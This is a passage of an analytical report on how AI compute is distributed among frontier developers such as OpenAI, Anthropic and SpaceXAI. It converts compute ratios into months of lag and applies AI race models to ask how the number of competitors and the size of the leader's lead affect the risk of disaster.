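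On the December 2025 figures, Anthropic had 1.9 times as much compute as SpaceXAI. Moving Colossus 1's roughly 280,000 H100e from SpaceXAI to Anthropic widens that gap to 4.4 times and narrows OpenAI's lead over Anthropic from 1.46 times to 1.19 times.

This calculation assumes nothing else changed, but SpaceX has kept building. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX's sites held about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026. After Colossus 1 went to Anthropic, that left SpaceXAI about 1.1 million, more than it had in December. Google was due to start renting another 110,000 GPUs, or about 280,000 H100e, in October for $920 million a month. Including a smaller contract with the startup Reflection AI, SpaceX's total rental income would be about $28 billion a year, which it could spend on more chips for its own lab. SpaceX may have accepted a weaker competitive position for a year or two to afford a bigger fleet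 later.

The recipient matters just as much when the chips are new. The following table adds 1 million H100e to the December 2025 estimates. This is about half of what Broadcom shipped in TPUs in the third quarter of 2026.

| Recipient of 1 million extra H100e | Most compute | Ratio of first to second | Ratio of first to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra chips | OpenAI | 1.10 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | OpenAI | 1.73 | 4.5 |
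| Anthropic | Anthropic | 1.26 | 3.6 |
| SpaceXAI | OpenAI | 1.08 | 1.8 |
| All five, in proportion | OpenAI | 1.10 | 2.8 |
| An entrant starting from zero | OpenAI | 1.10 | 2.8 |

Giving the chips to Anthropic, which was third in compute, would widen both ratios, because Anthropic would then lead OpenAI by more than OpenAI had led Google DeepMind. Strengthening a trailing developer therefore doesn't always bring the field closer together. In the last row, the entrant would have as much compute as Meta's lab, raising the number of well-supplied developers to six without changing either ratio. The capability each developer would gain needs a separate calculation.

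### Has an entrant reached the frontier on alternative chips?

None of the American cases fits. xAI, now SpaceXAI, is the clearest recent example of a successful entrant. It started in 2023, and by the end of 2024 it had about as much compute as Anthropic, almost all of it from Nvidia chips. It needed money and unusually fast construction, but not a second chip designer.

Anthropic is the closest thing to a counterexample. It is a startup without its own cloud business, it has relied heavily on Trainium and TPUs, and it reached first place in 2026. But it was already a frontier developer in 2024, when it had only 209,000 H100e in total by Epoch AI's estimate, so alternative chips helped it grow from a strong position. Google DeepMind has trained its Gemini models on TPUs, but its parent company designs those chips, so it didn't depend on Google making them available to outsiders.

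Amazon is evidence that access to chips is not enough to make a company a frontier competitor. It designs Trainium, owns one of the largest stocks of AI compute, and has an internal lab that trains large models. But Epoch AI judges Google's and Meta's labs to be much more advanced than Amazon's and Microsoft's.

Chinese developers are harder to classify. Moonshot AI and Z AI were both within nine points of the leader in July 2026, and if either company trained its model on Huawei's chips, that model would be a counterexample. But Chinese companies have also bought Nvidia and AMD chips designed to comply with American export controls, so knowing that a developer is Chinese isn't enough to tell which chips it used. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) so far covers only developers based in the United States.

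Reflection AI is an entrant with a substantial compute contract, but it rents its chips from SpaceX, and they are presumably Nvidia's. It pays SpaceX $150 million a month, enough at the rate Google pays to rent about 46,000 H100e, less than 3% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

The test covers a short period. Google only recently began to let outsiders run TPUs in their own data centres, and a new company needs time to hire researchers and train several generations of models. A lack of entrants by late 2026 is good evidence that the first alternative chips went to established developers, but weaker evidence about what would happen if supply stayed plentiful for another three years.

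### Why chips follow revenue and credit

A supplier that sets aside a large number of chips for one customer needs that customer to keep paying. These cloud contracts typically run for about five years, and a company with little revenue can't credibly promise five years of payments.

*Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina 2026) puts Anthropic's TPU lease commitment at $125.2 billion over five years, or about $25 billion a year. Anthropic's total compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, according to its IPO prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing 2026). The lease alone will therefore cost more per year than all the compute Anthropic was using when it filed.

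Anthropic's total commitments are several times larger. Downing counts $800 billion in TPU and GPU contracts from the same filing that Forlini (2026) used for *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Very few companies could get anyone to sign contracts this large with them.

Anthropic could do this because its sales had grown so quickly. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. The suppliers still took a risk. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has to pay for the compute while its customers can leave at any time.

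A developer whose own credit isn't good enough can rely on a supplier's. According to the news site Forkast, the safest part of the debt financing Anthropic's TPUs carries Broadcom's credit rating instead of Anthropic's. Lenders will accept a lower interest rate because Broadcom has promised to cover losses. Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, about a third of the cost of the lease, through notes that could convert into Anthropic shares. Dina (2026) reported in *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* that Broadcom was itself trying to raise more than $60 billion to finance chips for Anthropic and others.

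The same arrangement could, in principle, help a new competitor enter. A chip designer that depends on a few huge customers has reason to want more customers, and it could guarantee a promising startup's lease. So far, the largest guarantees have gone to companies that already had billions in revenue. Broadcom's support for Anthropic and Nvidia's support for OpenAI both fit this pattern.

This can become self-reinforcing, because better models bring in revenue, revenue pays for chips, and chips help produce better models. Downing reports that less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill went to serving customers and most of the rest went to research and development. Much of its new supply therefore goes into the next generation of models. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between serving customers and research and development in 2025.

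In a simple projection by Epoch AI, the two companies together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their holdings every year while the world total triples. Their combined share grows by a third each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% after five. Factories and lenders may not keep up, so this isn't a forecast, but it shows that two developers could take most of the world's compute even while the total tripled every year.

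A trailing developer with a popular product can also earn enough revenue to outbid the current leader for chips, as Anthropic's growth in 2025 and 2026 shows.

### Suppliers that are also rivals

Google supplies Anthropic with chips and competes with it through Gemini. Amazon has its own AI models and is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Cape Fear Advisors counts $8 billion of Amazon investment between 2023 and 2025, and AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists another $5 billion in April 2026, with up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets certain milestones. Microsoft and Nvidia have also promised to invest, alongside Anthropic's $30 billion commitment to use Microsoft's cloud.

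Such a supplier has three ways to influence how far its customer gets.

**Price.** SpaceX's contract with Google shows how much a developer will pay when it is short of compute. The $920 million a month works out to about $4.50 per H100e-hour, compared with $1.30 to $1.60 for long-term rentals in August 2025 surveys cited by Epoch AI. Dina reports a related risk in Anthropic's prospectus, which warns that Broadcom's decisions on pricing and hardware could limit how much computing power Anthropic can buy.

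Google can assign a new TPU to DeepMind, its advertising systems or a cloud customer. When chips are scarce, supplying Anthropic leaves fewer for Gemini. Google was renting Nvidia chips from SpaceX while leasing TPUs to competitors, which suggests that it didn't have enough chips for every use.

A supplier can also decide who gets a new generation of chips first. A few months' delay matters when the top three developers are within four index points of one another, as in November 2026. Contracts may end early too. According to Cape Fear Advisors, either side can leave the Colossus agreement on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could take the chips back about three months after giving notice.

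These powers have limits. Google and Amazon earn money from every chip they rent out, and Amazon's stake in Anthropic gains value when Anthropic does well. A cloud company that cut off a customer to help its own lab would frighten other customers away. Anthropic also uses different chip designs from several suppliers, which makes each supplier easier to replace, although no other supplier could quickly replace all the Trainium chips in Indiana.

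An analyst should therefore record both who uses the compute and who could withdraw it. Other companies owned almost all of the 1.19 million H100e in Anthropic's row. SpaceXAI owned most of its 615,000 and could decide whether to train on them or rent them out. If the race became so close that Google valued first place above its rental income, Google could cut Anthropic's compute at the time Anthropic most needed it.

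### TorchTPU and smaller customers

Software also makes alternative chips harder to adopt. Most AI developers write their programs in PyTorch, a free toolkit created by Meta that programmers have spent years tuning for Nvidia GPUs. *Google unveils TorchTPU in a push to break Nvidia's stranglehold* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that, by some accounts, more than 85% of AI applications use PyTorch. Google's researchers mainly used a different toolkit, JAX, so outside teams that wanted to use Google's TPUs had to rewrite their code or accept an awkward conversion.

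Simpson (2026), in *Introducing TorchTPU*, describes three problems with the earlier conversion software, which Google released in 2020. Programmers had to mark by hand which parts of their code the system should translate for the TPU, translation was slow, and the software couldn't run instructions one at a time, as PyTorch users normally do when testing an idea.

TorchTPU, which Google released as open-source software on 20 October 2026, removes most of that work. In the simplest case, a programmer changes the word "cuda", the name of Nvidia's software, to "tpu". Google and Meta developed TorchTPU together from mid-2025 and checked that the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, run without further changes. Simpson notes that a program designed for a GPU still won't reach a TPU's top speed until someone adapts it. Amazon released TorchNeuron, a similar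 product for Trainium, in the same week as TorchTPU.

One of Google's engineering leads told The Stack that the TPU should be "an obvious choice for any PyTorch user". Small developers could gain the most from this. Anthropic can afford engineers for each kind of chip in a mixed fleet, while a startup with 30 programmers may have to stay with one kind. If TorchTPU works well, such a startup could rent whichever chips are cheapest that month.

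However, the known users are large. Simpson writes that TorchTPU already runs training and inference for "some of the largest Google Cloud customers", of which Tom's Hardware names only Meta. Wheatley mentions two startups, Inferact and RadixArk, but they don't train frontier models of their own. They make tools for serving models and helped Google with compatibility. In April, Google's engineers presented the project in *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) as a response to models that now run on clusters of around 100,000 chips, which few companies can afford.

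Six weeks after the release, no smaller developer was publicly known to have used TorchTPU to train a model near the frontier. Downloads would be poor evidence of a change, because students and hobbyists can download the software too. Better evidence would be a company outside Epoch AI's table announcing a large training run on TPUs and disclosing who was paying for it.

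## Estimating how far extra compute closes the gap

Once an analyst knows which developer will use a batch of chips, they can estimate how much time those chips are worth. A short formula converts a compute ratio, such as 1.5 to 1, into months. The result measures only the gap in compute, and developers with less compute have sometimes had the better model.

### From a compute ratio to months

Suppose the leader's compute grows fourfold every year. Then t months ago, the leader had its present compute divided by 4^(t/12). A rival whose compute is smaller by a factor R is where the leader was when 4^(t/12) equalled R. Solving for t gives

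gap in months = 12 × ln(R) / ln(4)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Compute that quadruples in a year doubles in six months, so a rival with half the leader's compute is six months behind, and a rival with a quarter is a year behind.

Based on the December 2025 medians for compute use, Google DeepMind was 0.8 compute-months behind OpenAI, Anthropic 3.3, Meta 4.8 and SpaceXAI 9.0. A lag of 9.0 compute-months means that SpaceXAI ended the year with about as much compute as OpenAI had in March. With a cut-off of six compute-months, four of the five developers count as close competitors.

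The fourfold rate comes mainly from OpenAI's record. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute rose from 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million two years later, a 17-fold increase. The electrical power of its data centres tripled each year, and more efficient chips accounted for the rest of the growth. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have five to six gigawatts by the end of 2026, which implies roughly another fourfold rise.

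Spending is a less direct check. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimated that OpenAI's spending grew threefold a year. Historically, a dollar has bought about 30% more compute each year, so tripling spending should buy about 3.9 times the compute. That conversion is less reliable for 2026, when rental prices rose. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that $5 billion of that quarter's compute came from short-term contracts, which Anthropic said cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. Its spending therefore grew faster than its supply of chips.

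A slower growth rate makes every gap longer, because the leader would have needed more time to build up the same compute ratio. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that new capacity worldwide grows about 2.5-fold a year. If OpenAI's compute grew at that rate, Anthropic would be 5.0 months behind, Meta 7.3 and SpaceXAI 13.6, and only three developers would be within six months.

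### Four supply changes

The table applies four changes to the December 2025 medians. Each entry shows how many months a developer trails whoever has the most compute.

| Who gains 50% | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Meta | SpaceXAI | Within six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 9.0 | 4 |
| All five | 0 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 9.0 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 8.4 | 12.5 | 2 |
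| Anthropic | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 4 |
| SpaceXAI | 0 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 5 |

If every developer gains 50% more compute, the gaps between them stay the same, however many chips that takes. If only OpenAI gains 50%, its lead over second place grows from 0.8 months to 4.3, and the number of close competitors falls from four to two. If only Anthropic gains 50%, it takes first place by 0.2 months, which is too little to matter, and the number of close competitors stays at four.

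In the SpaceXAI case, SpaceXAI moves to within 5.5 months of OpenAI, which raises the number of developers inside the cut-off from four to five, but OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is still 0.8 months. An analyst would need to report both measures, because the number of competitors alone would suggest that competition had intensified and the leader's margin alone would suggest that nothing had changed.

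A 50% gain in compute is always worth 3.5 months, but it takes about 308,000 H100e for SpaceXAI and about 872,000 for OpenAI. A batch of 300,000 H100e, roughly the size of Colossus 1, would be worth 3.4 months to SpaceXAI, 1.9 to Anthropic and 1.4 to OpenAI. Extra chips therefore change the field most when they go to the developer with the fewest.

The benefit of a single delivery also fades. Suppose SpaceXAI receives its 308,000 H100e once, while its other compute and OpenAI's both quadruple over the following year. SpaceXAI would then be 8.0 months behind, one month less than without the delivery. To stay 5.5 months behind, it would need the extra supply to quadruple too. Long contracts for several gigawatts therefore matter more than one large purchase.

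### The same changes at the ends of the ranges

The uncertainty in the medians is larger than many of these gaps, so the next table repeats the exercise using both ends of Epoch AI's 90% ranges.

| Estimates used | First place, lead in months | Lead if the leader gains 50% | First place if Anthropic gains 50% | Within six months | The same, if SpaceXAI gains 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All medians | OpenAI, 0.8 | 4.3 | Anthropic, by 0.2 | 4 | 5 |
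| All low | OpenAI, 1.9 | 5.4 | Anthropic, by 0.1 | 3 | 4 |
| All high | Google DeepMind, 1.3 | 4.8 | Anthropic, by 0.1 | 4 | 4 |
| OpenAI high, others low | OpenAI, 6.7 | 10.2 | OpenAI, by 4.7 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI low, others high | Google DeepMind, 3.4 | 6.9 | Anthropic, by 0.1 | 3 | 3 |

The last two rows are outer limits, because the estimates are unlikely to be wrong in opposite directions at once. The last row also puts Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, which Epoch AI considers almost certainly false. Even without those rows, either OpenAI or Google DeepMind could be the leader, and there could be three or four close competitors.

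The direction of each change is much more certain than the resulting number of competitors. Extra chips bring SpaceXAI 3.5 months closer in every row, but bring it inside the six-month cut-off in only two. A claim that a supply deal "adds a fifth frontier competitor" therefore depends on a cut-off and a median that could both easily have been different.

The definition of a developer's compute can matter as much as these errors. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and Epoch AI probably leaves that compute out of OpenAI's total, though it includes the equivalent compute in Anthropic's. Adding it could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%. An increase of 25% is worth 1.9 months, more than twice OpenAI's median lead over Google DeepMind. The argument for leaving it out is that OpenAI can't switch those chips to research.

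### Compute-months and capability-months

By late November 2026, Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis index, although it had ranked third in compute eleven months earlier. This is partly because the compute figures were out of date by then. If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and a dollar bought both companies the same amount of compute, the gap between them would have shrunk from 3.3 compute-months to about one. Anthropic had also rented Colossus 1.

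OpenAI's first place also depends on which index is used. In September, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On software engineering alone, Anthropic led by 167 to 164. In December 2025, OpenAI and Google had held the top two places in both compute and capability. Epoch AI scored GPT-5.2 Pro at 155.1 and Gemini 3 Pro at 153.1, with overlapping error ranges. Compute therefore predicted the top of the ECI fairly well, but it poorly predicted who would have the best coding model.

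Chinese developers are a stronger counterexample. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z AI combined. A tenfold ratio equals 20 compute-months, yet Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by only seven months on average. Something other than compute must have made up much of the difference.

### How much of progress comes from compute

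*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is a statistical study of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, to its training compute, release period and developer. The release period captures methods that all developers share, and the developer term captures what one company does better than others, including its data and engineering. The remaining variation in scores is specific to individual models.

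Their main result is that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. The figure comes from breaking down the scores of the best models in the first and last periods, which were a Meta model and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute's share was 77% for the Meta model and 88% for GPT-4.5. Over the same time, the training compute of the top models grew about 5,000-fold, while shared progress in methods was worth only a factor of 7.5.

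This is good evidence about why the frontier moved, but much weaker evidence about which of two rivals will be ahead. Compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and 45% among the major developers' models. Efficiency also varies widely within a single company. After allowing for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

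The five developers in the running example differ in compute by less than a factor of three. In the regression, ten times the training compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. If OpenAI's and SpaceXAI's training runs differed as much as their total compute did, OpenAI would score about 85% where SpaceXAI scored 80%. An unusually good or bad training run could easily outweigh that difference, so among developers this close, extra compute makes a developer more likely to lead but doesn't guarantee it.

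Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. Ho attributes much of the gain to data. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released nearly six years earlier. The two designs are too similar for algorithms alone to explain that gain. Developers have also moved from raw web pages to filtered and synthetic text, and they spend billions of dollars on data.

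Some improvements help large developers more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and with the older LSTM design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The researchers attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured logarithmically, to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. If that's right, a developer that gains compute also gets more out of methods it already knows. But the estimate extends results from small experiments by about five orders of magnitude, so it may not hold for frontier models.

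Nobody has measured the contribution of talent separately. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs. It also notes that OpenAI and Google developed the Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models. But OpenAI and Google also have a lot of compute, which attracts many researchers, so it is hard to separate the effect of their ideas from the effect of their chips.

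### How quickly methods spread

A developer short of compute can copy what the leaders have worked out. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, several companies released their own within months, some using several times less training compute. In protein structure prediction, a small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months.

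Cloutier and colleagues found that an open-weight model took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. In the agent era, open-weight models took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2. The delay also varies by subject, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that open-weight models lag by six to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. Copying can't reduce the delay to zero, because even a developer that understood a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a training run.

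Distillation probably saves more compute than copying published ideas. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that it makes a developer several times as efficient across a broad range of tasks, but not ten times. If "several" means three to five, distillation is worth 10 to 14 compute-months. Subtracting that from the 20 months of a tenfold compute gap leaves 6 to 10 months, close to the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed. The match is rough and may be partly luck, but distillation may help explain why a tenfold compute disadvantage hasn't produced a 20-month gap.

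The compute gaps among the top American developers are much smaller than tenfold. Most methods spread between these developers in both directions, so it is unclear how the methods affect their ranking.

### Research compute and serving compute

Only research compute directly improves models, and in 2025 that was about half of OpenAI's total. Epoch AI's somewhat speculative estimate is that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and training and $2.7 billion on serving users, which puts research at 60%. If chips were split in the same proportions as spending, OpenAI had about 870,000 H100e for research and Anthropic about 720,000. The gap then falls from 3.3 compute-months to 1.7, which makes Anthropic's later lead less surprising.

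The adjustment is larger for small developers because they have fewer users. Research took 79% of MiniMax's compute spending in the first nine months of 2025 and 95% of Z AI's in the first half of the year. Doubling Z AI's half-year figures to approximate a full year implies that Anthropic outspent it about 18-fold on all compute but 11-fold on research compute.

A developer that has to turn customers away could use all of a new data centre to serve them, which would leave its next model unchanged in the short run. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) predicted that by the end of 2027 the leading company would use only about a fifth of its compute for outside customers and 35% for experiments. OpenAI was far from that split in 2025. Outsiders mostly have to infer these shares from financial figures, but Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*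 proposes that companies disclose how they allocate compute. If Anthropic's rivals also disclosed their allocations, analysts could compare research compute directly.

More research compute speeds up the search for better methods as well as allowing larger training runs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

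With the same labour, 50% more research compute would speed up software progress by 20%. A developer that kept this advantage for a year would make more than fourteen months' worth of progress in that time, so its position would keep improving after the chips arrived.

Labour in this formula includes work by AI agents, which also run on chips. If agents did all the work, 50% more compute would supply 50% more of both inputs and make progress 50% faster. Estimates differ on how close developers are to this. METR, which evaluates AI models, attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have expanded its research compute to keep up with its more productive researchers, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share to less than half. Anthropic told investors in November that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically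 accelerated progress attributable to AI. As agents contribute more, a compute-month is worth more in capability and the 2022–2025 evidence becomes less useful.

### When a lower chip price helps an entrant

An entrant starts much further behind OpenAI than SpaceXAI does. To be within six compute-months of OpenAI in December 2025, it would have needed about 870,000 H100e, roughly 19 times what Reflection AI appears to be getting under its contract with SpaceX. If OpenAI's compute keeps growing fourfold a year, that requirement will grow at the same rate.

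The compute needed to reach any given level of capability falls quickly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates in which it halves every six to eight months. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. But an entrant that matches last year's best model is still behind today's, and the frontier will have advanced again by the time it catches up.

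Three growth rates determine whether entry gets easier. Let the frontier developers' compute grow by a factor g each year, the price of a unit of compute fall by a factor h, and the entrant's efficiency relative to the leaders improve by a factor a. The compute bill for a competitive model then changes each year by a factor of

g / (h × a)

and it falls only if h × a is greater than g. With g at 4 and h at 1.3, a would have to exceed 3.1 every year. General progress in algorithms doesn't count towards a, because the leaders benefit from it too. Distillation does count, but it is more like a one-time discount than an advantage that triples each year. If a stays at 1, the bill triples annually.

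In Mertens and colleagues' data, among major developers, the compute needed to reach a low fixed score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over roughly the same period in which the compute of the top models rose about 5,000-fold. A company aiming only for the old score could therefore enter with far less compute, while one trying to match the leader needed far more.

If an alternative designer offers an entrant chips at half the usual price, the entrant's bill halves, but if the bill triples every year, it returns to its old level in about seven months. If the leaders get the same discount, even that advantage disappears, because the ratio between two developers' compute is then the ratio between their budgets. Budgets are very unequal. China's six leading AI companies, for example, earn about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue.

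A lower price does help an entrant if the leaders can't take full advantage of it, for instance because they lack buildings or electricity for more chips. A lower price would also help if the leaders' spending levelled off. Epoch AI expects the largest developers' compute growth to slow once they use most of the world's compute, because fourfold growth would then require AI investment, already close to $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually. If the leaders' budgets stopped growing, their compute would grow only as fast as chips got cheaper. In the formula, g would equal h, and any gain in relative efficiency would bring an entrant closer.

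## Reading the risk from the number of competitors and the size of the lead

Compute estimates give an analyst a count of close competitors and a lead in months, and a race model turns those figures into an estimate of danger. Several later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which describes teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. In most versions of that race, extra teams and shorter leads both make disaster more likely. But only the lead affects the risk once the teams know their relative positions, and in one case extra teams make the race safer.

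### How the race works

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and chooses a safety of 0.6, while a weaker team has 0.7 and chooses 0.3. The weaker team wins by 0.4 to 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. The stronger team's extra care does not lower that chance, because only the winner's AI gets built.

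A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity* and ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The size of μ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 5, capabilities span five times that amount, so a weak team usually can't win by being reckless. If μ is 0.5, even the weakest team can beat a fully careful leader by dropping its precautions.

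Armstrong and colleagues solve the race for its Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know.

### Nobody knows any capability

A team may not know its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work.

Since no team can tell itself apart from the others, all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and losing to a rival is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es, and the team gains ε × es/μ. Against that, the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. That costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

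es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

with a maximum of 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Below the maximum, doubling the number of teams halves safety. With more rivals, a team is less likely to be the winner whose precautions count, but it gains just as much ground by cutting them.

### Each team knows only its own capability

A team's safety can now depend on its capability, x. In equilibrium, the most capable team still wins, so a team with capability x wins if all n − 1 others are weaker, which has probability (x/μ)^(n−1). Weighing the gain from a small cut in safety against its cost, as before, gives

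e(n − 1) × s(x) = x × (1 − s′(x))

where s′(x) is how fast safety rises with capability. The last term appears because stronger rivals also take more precautions, which squeezes the scores together and lets a small cut overtake more of them. A straight line solves the equation:

s(x) = x/K, where K = e(n − 1) + 1

Again the maximum is 1, so any team with a capability of K or more takes complete precautions, and only weaker teams take risks. Averaging 1 − s(x) over the possible winners gives the risk of disaster:

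- if μ is less than K, risk = 1 − nμ/((n + 1)K)
- if μ is K or more, risk = K^n/((n + 1)μ^n)

Adding a team raises K, so every team below the new threshold takes less care than it would have in a smaller field.

### Everyone knows every capability

Let Δ be the difference in capability between the leader and the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety just below s − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with probability s − Δ. If it stays behind instead, it gets (1 − e)s from the leader's success. The runner-up is indifferent when

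s − Δ = (1 − e)s, so s = Δ/e

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, the highest it can choose without tempting the runner-up to overtake, or 1 if its lead Δ is at least e.

For example, take a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.2. The runner-up would accept that risk, since losing is worth nothing to it. If the leader chose 0.3 instead, the runner-up could overtake only by taking no precautions at all, which would guarantee a disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6, because second place is worth something to the runner-up and overtaking is less tempting.

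The number of teams doesn't appear in this rule, so extra teams matter only because they tend to shorten the lead. If n teams' capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and μ, they divide that range into n + 1 gaps that are equal on average, so the expected lead is μ/(n + 1). According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), firms invest less in safety when there are more of them because the top two are more often close together.

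If μ is no more than e, the risk averaged over all possible leads is

risk = 1 − μ/(e(n + 1))

When μ and e both equal 1, the risk is 0.67 with two teams and 0.83 with five. If μ is larger than e, some leads are larger than complete safety requires, and the excess adds (μ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)μ^n) to the formula.

Each additional team shortens the expected lead by less than the one before. A third team shortens it by a quarter, and a sixth by a seventh. These are averages, and a typical entrant would have less effect. If a sixth team draws from the same range as the other five, it has a one-in-three chance of finishing in the top two, and otherwise the lead doesn't change. A real entrant usually starts well behind, so it is even less likely to change the lead.

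### When extra teams make the race safer

The table shows the risk of disaster when enmity is 0.5.

| What teams know | μ | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Nothing | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Their own capability | 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Their own capability | 5 | 0.03 | 0.013 |
| Every capability | 2 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Every capability | 5 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Going from two teams to five lowers the risk in one row, where teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking.

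The most capable team wins, and only teams below the capability threshold K take risks, so the winner is risky only if every team is below K. With two teams, K is 1.5. At μ = 5, each team has a 30% chance of being below it, so both are below it 9% of the time. With five teams, K rises to 3, which makes each team more likely to skimp on precautions, but all five are below K only 7.8% of the time. When they are, the best of the five is usually near the threshold and takes most precautions. Its average risk is one in six, compared with one in three for the best of two. The overall risk is therefore about 1.3% with five teams and 3% with two.

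At μ = 2, the higher threshold determines the result. With five teams, K exceeds the highest possible capability, so whoever wins has skimped on safety. The reversal begins at μ ≈ 3.8, where the risk is only about 5% for either number of teams. Extra teams therefore reduce the risk only in races that were already fairly safe.

The exception also depends on secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues note that splitting up teams on purpose would work only if the new teams couldn't remember one another's capabilities. Frontier developers' test scores are public and their compute is roughly known, although some keep their best models private for months. This is closer to the case where all teams know one another's capabilities, in which the exception disappears.

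In a newer model, the effect of adding competitors depends on where the danger comes from. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models identical labs that each choose how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. Faster research improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize but adds to a danger that all the labs share. Gan first assumes that if labs spend a given share of their compute on this research, the total danger is the same however many labs there are, so each lab accounts for a smaller part of it when there are more of them. In the main scenario, two labs each spend 11% of their compute on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. Three labs each spend 50%, and the chance is 75%. Four labs each spend 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance is 81%. The two figures for three labs are inputs to the scenario,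 so the result is how the risk changes with the number of labs.

If each lab instead adds a fixed danger, the incentive to pursue the prize is strongest with three labs and weakens as more join, because each has a smaller chance of winning. Individual labs may then slow down as the field grows. But total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five, because each new lab adds its own danger. More careful behavior by each developer in a larger field therefore doesn't show that the field as a whole is safer.

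### The lead rule and the five developers

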